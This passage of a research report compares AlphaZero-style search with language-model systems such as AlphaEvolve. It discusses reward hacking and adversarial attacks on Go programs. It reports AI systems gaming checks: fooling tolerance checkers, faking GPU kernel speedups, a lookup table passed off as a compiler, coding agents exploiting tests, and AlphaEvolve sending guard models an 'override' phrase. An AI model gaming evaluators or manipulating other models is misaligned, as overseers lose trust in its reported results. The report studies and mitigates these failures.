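AlphaZero needs millions of games to learn which moves are worth trying. A language model has already learned a lot about programming and mathematics in training, so thousands of proposals can be enough. The evolutionary loop still matters. When Novikov and colleagues kept giving the model the original program instead of improved ones, it found worse ways to multiply matrices. Results also got worse when they removed background information from the prompt or used only a small language model.

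AlphaEvolve's starting program used gradient descent to adjust all the terms together until their sum came close to the target tensor, instead of playing AlphaTensor's game of subtracting one term at a time. Over 15 rounds of changes, the language models added random noise to help the program explore, and a penalty that pushed the numbers in the terms towards whole or half values. The evaluator then rounded these numbers and checked that the resulting method was exact. The program that found the records was still a specialised search, but a language model had written much of it.

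### AlphaProof, a hybrid

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero-style search to prove mathematical statements. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In the search, the state is what remains to be proved, and a move is the next proof step. To prove that n(n + 1) is always even, for example, the first move might split the problem into even n and odd n. Lean checks the step and returns two smaller problems, both of which AlphaProof must solve.

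Lean gives the search exact rules, as in chess, but mathematicians write most of their problems in ordinary language. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers automatically translated 80 million statements into Lean and used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof to prove them. Even a mistranslated statement can be useful practice, because Lean can still check a proof of the statement as written.

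AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind (2024) called this the first AI result at the level of a silver medallist. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes AlphaProof's method.

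By then, general models had already done better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) notes that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and a model from OpenAI both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. Georgiev and colleagues still used AlphaProof in one project, where AlphaEvolve found a construction for a version of the Kakeya problem, Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. But general models can now translate proofs into Lean too, as OpenAI's did for its proof about the exponent of matrix multiplication.

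### Language models in chip design

AlphaChip decides where to put a chip's components. The language-model work published so far mostly concerns an earlier stage, in which engineers write code that describes what the circuits do. It therefore hasn't directly replaced AlphaChip, though much of the effort has gone into that earlier stage.

AlphaEvolve's first contribution was a small one, removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that later design software found the same saving by itself.

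OpenAI's results are more substantial. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the changes reduced logic-gate area by about 13% in the unit that processes lists of numbers and about 10% in the unit that multiplies matrices. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and took one clock cycle instead of two.

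These figures measure only parts of the chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the whole chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as rival systems at peak throughput. That advantage also depends on the chip's memory, network and software, so it isn't clear how much came from AI-designed circuits.

OpenAI's models also rewrote circuit descriptions for AMD. 凤凰网 reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture, which is better evidence than a benchmark score.

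In a separate test, the models improved two small open-source processor cores and designed another from a written specification. According to *OpenAI优化RISC-V内核的相关成果，会开源出来给大家用吗？*, an AI-generated article by 赛博工位 (2026), the score was the number of instructions the core completed in simulation, with a limit on the core's area. If so, the test measured speed under fixed conditions, not whether the cores would make good products.

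A startup went further and had AI agents design a processor called Frostbite. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) explains that people chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. According to Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that runs instructions in sequence. On the 15 programs not used for tuning, the figure was 3.83. The lower figure is the better guide to performance on new programs, though both come from tests before manufacture.

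AlphaChip's creators have also turned to language models. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence, which trained a model from scratch for its chip-design platform. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a general-purpose version that anyone can download. This version cost $32 million to develop and scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests coding agents. The score suggests that it uses software tools well, but doesn't show whether it can design chips. Ricursive still used reinforcement learning, with 1.4 million practice attempts, to improve the model at coding and similar tasks.

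### Where specialised search still has an advantage

The clearest case is fast decisions, for which a small trained network is a much simpler choice than a language model. The network that Mao and colleagues trained to control video compression took 15 milliseconds per decision. Language models write their answers in tokens, or short pieces of text. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño's shortest time per token for a 120-billion-parameter model was 0.69 milliseconds. At that speed, the model could write only about 20 tokens in 15 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to process the prompt.

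The language model can also write a fast rule in advance instead of making each decision itself, as AlphaEvolve did for Google's data-centre scheduler. Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose this rule over a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it. They give no figures for the rejected approach and don't say whether it was the AlphaZero scheduler that Google DeepMind had tried earlier.

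Traditional methods also have an advantage when candidates can be tested very quickly. If a computer can check a candidate in a microsecond, it can test millions in the time a language model takes to propose one. Georgiev and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using AlphaEvolve to write search programs instead of solutions. Each program might run for 100 seconds and be scored on the best object it found, so one proposal from the language model could lead to millions of trials. AlphaEvolve still sometimes performed poorly when small improvements to a program didn't steadily raise its score.

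Search agents can also be small enough to train and run locally, like Dorfer and colleagues' power-grid agent, but this advantage is shrinking. Ricursive says its 65-billion-parameter model runs efficiently on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop machine. Georgiev and colleagues used a cheap language model to beat the published record on one simple mathematical problem, at a cost of a few dollars. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

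No published test seems to have given language-model systems and game-derived search the same problem, evaluator and computing budget. For multiplying matrices of every size up to 5×5 by 5×5, AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known methods that work outside special cases such as arithmetic modulo 2. But it came more than two years after AlphaTensor and used a different kind of search, so the result doesn't show how much the language model contributed.

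### New bets on learning from experience

Some developers of game-playing agents think language models are the wrong foundation. Fortune (2026) reported in January that David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company plans to build a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge through reinforcement learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who represent one of its investors, describe an agent that learns without pre-training or imitating people.

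AlphaZero is a good argument for this plan because it surpassed human players without studying their games. But chess has exact rules, and AlphaZero could easily generate as many practice games as it needed. Huang and Lin write that the superlearner will learn in "a world built to teach it", which someone will have to build. They report no results showing whether the approach can compete with language models.

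Not all of Silver's former colleagues agree with this bet. Fortune reports that several who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero founded Reflection AI, which has since released a large language model.

### What a domain swap now takes

To build AlphaTensor, researchers had to design a game, a network and practice problems specifically for tensors. Most of that work was of no use for sorting code or video compression. With AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and colleagues could usually set up a new mathematical problem within a few hours.

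Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* gives a 5,000-character limit for the problem description. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the language models, the program database and the software that writes the prompts. The customer must supply a starting program and an evaluator.

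Writing the evaluator can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which goals led to valid solutions. Davis complained in 2025 that DeepMind didn't report how much human time or how many attempts its results required. A setup time of a few hours doesn't resolve that complaint, because it excludes the time spent revising the goal after seeing the first results.

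Davis also objects to calling AlphaEvolve "general-purpose", because it can work only on problems that a program can score. The system as a whole has that limit, but its language models are general. They can write almost any program and draw on knowledge from outside the task, whereas AlphaTensor could output only three lists of numbers at a time, whatever reward its designers gave it. The limits on what AlphaEvolve does therefore depend much more on the evaluator, including any mistakes in its scoring, and on what the computer running the programs lets them do.

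## What happens when the score differs from the goal?

In chess, the score is the goal, because a checkmate wins the game however the player reached it. Outside games, someone has to define the score, and it may contain a mistake or leave out part of what people want. A search agent tries to raise the score even when it has these flaws. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it *reward hacking* when a model settles on an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

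### How much a high score guarantees

The rewards in the applications so far range from mathematical proof to the output of a simulator. From the strongest guarantee to the weakest, they are roughly:

| Reward | What a high score guarantees | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact proof | The result is correct in every case | AlphaTensor's multiplication methods; AlphaProof's proofs |
| Tests on inputs | The program works on the tested inputs | AlphaDev's sorting routines, whose tests cover every ordering; its VarInt decoder, whose 80 tests cover only common uses |
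| Measured performance | The result did well on that machine, under those conditions | Running times for AlphaTensor and AlphaDev; bitrate for MuZero-RC |
| Estimated proxy | The result did well on something that tends to go with quality | AlphaChip's proxy cost; MuZero-RC's PSNR; synthesis routes built from reactions that probably work |
| Simulated outcome | The result works if the simulator is right | Control pulses for qubits; switching on power grids; ARTUµ's training missions |

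The order isn't strict. A well-tested simulator, such as a load-flow calculation, can be more reliable than a crude proxy. Google's data-centre scheduler is hard to place in this order because Google hasn't said whether its trials used live machines.

Even when a proof guarantees the answer, the question may not have been worth asking. AlphaEvolve showed that in 11 dimensions, 593 equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Davis questioned how much mathematicians would care about the extra sphere. Proof is also unavailable for most problems. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that a reliable verifier provides strong evidence, but only in fields where a program can check the answer.

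An evaluator can test only some of the cases a task covers. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a puzzle from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad about covering an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving one cell uncovered in every row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for those sizes, but its program did well on some other sizes and badly on the rest.

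### Why more search widens the gap

A stronger search finds higher scores, but part of a high score may be error. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent tries n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
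| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The variances of quality and error add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best score averages about 2.51 × √2, or 3.5. Since quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that on average.

In this model, more search is still worthwhile because true quality keeps rising, but the score overstates that quality by 1.1 with ten candidates and by 2.7 with 10,000. If the score were noisier, with an error standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the winning score would be true quality.

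The result also depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) is named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Errors are light-tailed if large values are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution. The paper proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then selecting for higher and higher scores raises the expected true quality without limit.

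Suppose instead that the errors are heavy-tailed, so that one candidate in ten has an error above 10, one in a hundred above 100, one in a thousand above 1,000, and so on. Among 10,000 candidates, the largest error almost certainly exceeds 1,000, while nearly all the true qualities lie between −4 and 4. The candidate with the largest error therefore almost always gets the highest score. Since its error is unrelated to its quality, its expected quality is about 0, no better than that of a candidate picked at random.

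A bug in the scoring code can act like a heavy-tailed error. Most candidates never trigger it, but one that does may score higher than any valid solution could. Averaging many evaluations, as AlphaZero does, doesn't correct the error because the bug produces the same wrong score every time. Training then makes the moves that led to that score more likely.

### Loopholes in simulators and mathematical checkers

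Researchers in evolutionary computing had met this problem by the early 1990s, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures by selecting the ones that moved fastest. A tall creature could reach a high speed by falling over, so Sims let each creature settle on the ground before the test began. The flaw was in the score, since falling over obeyed the simulated physics. Sims also warned that evolution would exploit any bug in the simulator that gave creatures free energy, even a rounding error.

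AlphaEvolve's users had similar trouble in mathematics. One task was to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. *Math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025) explains that the first checker treated distances as equal if they matched to within a tiny tolerance. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. If four corners lie within a billionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any fifth corner differ by at most a billionth, so the checker would accept those distances as equal.

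Georgiev and colleagues closed the loophole by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so that the same error counted for more when corners were squeezed together. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner was equally far from three others, which mathematicians already knew existed, but none in which every corner was equally far from four others.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes mathematicians' search for a function that measures progress as a step-by-step procedure smooths out a singularity, a point where a curve or surface isn't smooth. The information the program received included a count of the objects created so far, and some early candidates used this as a loophole. The count shows how long the procedure has been running, not whether it is making progress.

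Georgiev and colleagues also tried a logic puzzle in which a correct answer scored worse than a trick. Three guards stand in front of three doors hiding prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. Cheap language models played the guards, and AlphaEvolve wrote a program to question them. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that logically guarantees $110, but it averaged only $83 because the guards often misunderstood its convoluted questions.

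Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried manipulation. Its final version told the guards that "a critical system override is now in effect" and ordered them to tell the truth, which won $110 every time. The change of approach was visible in the comments AlphaEvolve left in its code.

### Fake speedups for GPU kernels

The best-known exploit of 2025 involved GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. In February, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models propose kernels and evolutionary search keeps the fastest. Sakana claimed the kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks.

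Outsiders failed to confirm the speedups. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that a memory exploit in the evaluation code let the kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana admitted this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

The company had used KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one kind of memory exploit, in which the kernel does nothing and the evaluation code looks for its output in memory that still holds the correct answer. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists several simpler cheats, such as running a new kernel and ignoring its output, or putting the new code in a branch that never runs.

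Sakana's researchers later measured the effect of such loopholes (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). Their improved system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when they excluded the flawed tasks. In some of these, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could exceed them, and in others the outputs hardly changed with the input. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Part of the drop in the average may come from excluding legitimate speedups, because other flawed tasks had inefficient reference code that a correct kernel could easily beat.

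### When a tree search prefers the cheat

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a search program directs a language model, using 30 programming tasks that ranged from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The written instructions required features to work both individually and in combination. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked the combinations. In some runs, a tree-search program called AIDE kept a tree of versions of the code and had the language model work on the most promising one. Unlike AlphaZero, AIDE has no policy or value network of its own.

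One task was to write a compiler for the language C. In one run, an early version contained 7,900 lines of compiler code and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version had no compiler in it and looked up the answers in a 2,900-line table, which the language model had made by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing their outputs. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE compared only the scores on the visible tests, so it chose the table over the compiler.

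Such deliberate cheating was rare. Code failed the hidden tests much more often because features that worked separately didn't work together, which may be an honest failure. The gap also appeared without tree search. Claude Code, one of the coding agents, did 43 to 48 percentage points worse on the hidden tests both with AIDE, which uses tree search, and with simpler methods that refine one version at a time.

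An earlier experiment by the same group looked at longer searches. Language models optimised 43 GPU kernels, and the researchers then put the results into complete training programs. After 10 steps, the share of kernels that ran faster when tested alone was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that sped up the whole program. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points. The gap overstates cheating, because a genuine improvement to a small kernel may barely affect the speed of a large program. Still, most of the later gains in the score made little difference in use.

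Language models also exploit evaluators without any outer search. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts a finding by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's o3 often exploited the test environment instead of doing the research task. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes similar behaviour on realistic code-optimisation problems.

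The documented problems with AlphaChip's proxy cost and MuZero-RC's slideshows are milder. In both cases the scoring code worked as intended, but the score was incomplete.

This contrast doesn't show that AlphaZero-style search is safer. A language model that writes programs can memorise tests or interfere with the evaluator's memory, whereas AlphaTensor can output only lists of numbers. If a legal move triggered a bug, AlphaZero's search would favour it for the same reason AIDE chose the table. A fair comparison would give both kinds of agent the same flawed evaluator and the same ways to exploit it.

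### Exact arithmetic and cautious scores

Tao recommends replacing rounded decimals with exact arithmetic, or with interval arithmetic, which computes a range that is certain to contain the true value. Where uncertainty remains, the score should reflect the worst case.

The moving sofa problem, for example, asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A program that checks the shape's position only at separate moments could miss it passing through a wall in between. Georgiev and colleagues therefore counted only the parts they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional version, this gave AlphaEvolve's best sofa a volume of at least 1.81, although they estimate the actual volume at 1.84.

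Exact methods can also exclude good answers. To check whether a point lies on a line, Georgiev and colleagues restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts. This removed rounding errors, but some arrangements of points and lines are impossible under those restrictions. Exact arithmetic also cannot fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

### Hidden tests and extra metrics

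Memorising visible tests doesn't help an agent pass hidden ones. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used hidden tests to select better coding agents. One agent repeatedly rewrote another's code. Each rewritten agent worked on tasks with visible scores, but the researchers' program kept a rewrite only if it improved the hidden scores.

The group then tested the agents on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the selection. The original agent's kernels counted as reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent's in 32%. With so few cases, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and Srikanth and colleagues couldn't identify which changes caused it. One plausible candidate, a rule against picking a lucky outlier, never altered a choice. In another, unexpected change, the agent repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever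 one test case failed, instead of exploiting the flaw.

Hidden tests gradually lose their value if people keep using them to choose between candidates, because the selection effect applies to these tests too. A candidate can win by luck or by suiting those particular tests. Srikanth and colleagues therefore judged the final agents on four more benchmarks that had not influenced the selection.

Tests also miss whatever their writers didn't think of. Claude's C Compiler, which a language model wrote under human supervision, passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, all of them valid. But when Zhao and colleagues tried it on invalid programs, it accepted many that a compiler should reject. Adding visible tests has mixed effects. Tests of combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points.

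Using several metrics makes it harder for an agent to score well by exploiting a flaw in one of them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of plausible scores that all correlate well enough with the true one. Adding metrics helps only if they have different flaws. A kernel that returns a leftover answer from memory scores well on both speed and correctness, so checking both wouldn't catch it.

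### Checking finalists and limiting search

Engineers can also use a quick score to find promising candidates and a slower, more accurate tool to choose between them. In the earlier example with normal errors, the agent could take the 100 highest-scoring candidates out of 10,000 and measure the true quality of each. The best of these 100 would have an expected quality of about 3.8, compared with 2.7 for the top scorer and 3.9 for the best of all 10,000. With the heavy-tailed errors, the 100 candidates would be close to a random sample, but the best of them would still average 2.5, compared with roughly 0 for the top scorer.

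*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applied this idea to Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that had passed the correctness tests. If it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

*Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested chip layouts from six placement methods by running them through an open-source version of the complete design process, which is too slow to run on every layout an optimiser considers. As with grid switching, an agent that trains only on a quick score may keep producing layouts that fail the slow check.

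A check that takes fewer resources is to ask the language model whether its work exploits the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues tried this each time the score improved. Reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

The last option is to search less. Stopping after 10 steps instead of 100 would have avoided much of the gap in the kernel experiment. But when errors are normally distributed, less search also means worse results. Cutting the candidates from 10,000 to 100 reduces the overstatement from 2.7 to 1.8, and true quality falls by the same amount. Another common limit is a penalty on a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that this doesn't solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. Because the score keeps rising whether or not the results are getting better,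 engineers can find the right stopping point only by occasionally measuring true quality, or something closer to it than the score.

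## How do these agents fail in situations their training did not cover?

A search agent can choose badly even when its score is right. In Go, the score is the result of the game, yet people have learned to beat superhuman programs by steering them into positions that rarely came up in training. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent faces in use and those it faced in training.

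### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a second program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They adapted AlphaZero's method in three ways:

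- The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
- During its search, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies.
- It started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. KataGo also got more search per move as training went on.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

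They trained again against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It leads KataGo into building a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounds and captures the loop. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game in which the encirclement took more than 100 moves. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99%, and it often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that Go programs have trouble judging these cyclic groups, which are normally very rare.

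KataGo measures search in visits, which correspond roughly to AlphaZero's simulations. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and these were its results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and the adversary is so weak overall that amateurs can beat it.

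People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In August 2026, 凤凰网 reported that Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who once lost 3–0 to AlphaGo, had described a similar way to beat top programs with the same head start. In ordinary play, the programs are stronger. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 that July, but 凤凰网 notes that Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

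### Defences against the cyclic attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against networks with this defense, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing cyclic groups.

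In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first of the other two, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

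For the other defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which they trained from scratch by self-play. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points and may therefore misjudge a loop that spans much of the board, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

New adversaries beat all three defences:

| Defence | Visits per move | Won by a new adversary |
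|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used variants of the cyclic attack. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to stop. After the nine rounds, KataGo could reliably beat the eight adversaries it had trained against, but not the ninth, which had used only 26% as much compute as KataGo.

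The transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits even to the original adversary, which had never played it, so convolution can't fully explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is a cause, because an opponent with the same weakness may never create the positions that would expose it.

The defences did make attacks harder. Another adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version of KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

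*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, its measure of the attack's probability fell from 70% to 24%. This is a large improvement, but the attack could not adapt, and KataGo's earlier defences had also handled the original attack well.

KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new network misreads fewer complicated fights. The company gives no results against cyclic attacks, which are worth testing because the earlier transformer lost to them.

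### Why more search may not help

Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's search cancels out occasional misjudgements by averaging its evaluations of many positions. This works when the network rates some positions too high and others too low. In a cyclic trap, KataGo's value network makes the same mistake in position after position, so the average is wrong too.

The search could still find the trap by following the moves to the capture. But suppose the trap depends on three moves by the adversary, KataGo's policy network gives each a probability of 1%, and every position before the capture looks equally good. The selection rule then divides visits roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities, so about one simulation in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) reaches the capture. A search of 4,096 visits would almost certainly miss it, while one of 10 million would reach it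 about ten times.

Once the search finds the capture, it explores that branch more often. This may be why extra search reduces the adversary's win rate without bringing it near zero. In a real game, each move also brings the capture closer, but by the time a short search can find it, KataGo may be unable to save the group.

### Errors in MuZero's learned model

KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, but MuZero's relies on a learned model, which can also be wrong about what an action will do. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures these errors on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained 20 or 30 agents for each task.

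From a given state, they ran every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) through the learned model and compared the predicted total reward with the real one. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. Even for the agent's usual behaviour, errors grew as the model predicted further ahead.

In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also inaccurately estimated the value of the better policies the same agents learned later. If a model undervalues a good plan, a deeper search using that model may never choose it.

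He and colleagues then tested planning directly. They gave every action the same initial probability, so that the policy network no longer guided the search, and used random playouts instead of the value network. In the spacecraft task and Breakout, planning with the learned model failed completely. When the policy network guided the search again, planning improved on the policy network alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though much less than it did with the true rules. It did not help in Breakout.

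The policy network therefore also seems to keep MuZero's search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. This could become a handicap after the environment changes. If the best response is now an action the agent rarely took, the policy network steers the search away from it and the model predicts its result poorly.

Imperfect models can still be useful. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In 9×9 Go, the pictures became blurry after about 20 predicted moves, yet more search improved play. The value predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averages over 15 or 30 steps were more accurate than single predictions.

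In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, however, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move, possibly because errors built up in the deeper predictions. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that training the model to predict images as well as rewards made it slightly more accurate but did not change MuZero's behaviour much.

### Faults and changes in physical systems

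The earlier packing problem, with jobs of 3, 3, 4 and 5, shows how a fault can cause similar trouble. Suppose a fault reduces machine B's room from 8 to 7. Everything still fits, but only if B takes the 4 and A takes the 5, with a 3 on each. An agent trained on identical machines may put the 4 on A, as before, and then the 5 fits nowhere. Its response to the fault depends on how it makes decisions:

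- A search that uses the new limit can find the right packing without retraining, although the networks' first guesses may slow it down.
- A search that still uses the old limit predicts that the old plan will work perfectly.
- A policy network acting alone probably repeats its old choice, unless its input includes the limits and they varied during training.
- A learned model trained only on the old machines may predict success until it has learned from new records.

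Fuxjäger and colleagues found occasional severe overloads when they tested day-ahead grid plans under altered winds. Outdated information caused these overloads too. The test doesn't show how an agent would perform if it could recalculate with the current wind.

A fault can also remove an action, for instance when a switch jams. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied this in self-play agents, mostly in small poker games, by letting an attacker choose which actions to remove. In a version of poker with 50 states, targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal, and in one with 5,531 states it did 4.8 times as much. The agents did not recover with longer training.

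These agents did not use AlphaZero's search, and a card game is a poor model of a power grid. But the result is a reason for caution about tests that imitate faults by disconnecting lines at random, as the grid simulator used by Dorfer and colleagues does. A storm can disable several neighbouring lines just when the operator needs them most.

Demand also changes, so a scheduler trained on last year's computing jobs may pack machines badly when a new service sends larger jobs. MuZero-RC was tested on a mild version of this problem, with some unfamiliar target bitrates, and still saved bitrate on average. Gradual changes are easier to handle because operators can notice worsening results and retrain the agent, switching to a conventional controller in the meantime if needed.

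People may also change their behaviour because of the agent. If a scheduler starts small jobs sooner, its users have a reason to split up large ones. Power-plant owners could change their prices once they learn when a grid agent usually relies on their plants. A simulator with fixed demand and prices would leave out these reactions, which can happen even if nobody wants the agent to fail.

### Systems with and without an opponent

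Rare weaknesses matter much more when an agent has an opponent. Suppose a grid agent fails in one situation in a million and makes a decision every five minutes. If situations arise by chance, it will fail about once in ten years. An opponent who can create one of the situations where it fails can make the agent fail whenever they like. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Years of good results in ordinary use are therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand an attack.

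The high win rates in Go are a poor guide to how often a video encoder will fail, because people who upload videos have little to gain from confusing its rate control. An encoder's mistakes also usually just waste some bits or lower picture quality. The Go results are more relevant to a military sensor like the radar ARTUµ controlled, because an enemy has a strong reason to look for weaknesses.

Even so, an attacker may not be able to practise against the real system, whereas Wang and colleagues could play KataGo as often as they liked. Without further training, their adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Keeping a system secret would therefore offer some protection, but less once people understand the weakness. The Go expert on the team used the adversary's strategy to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

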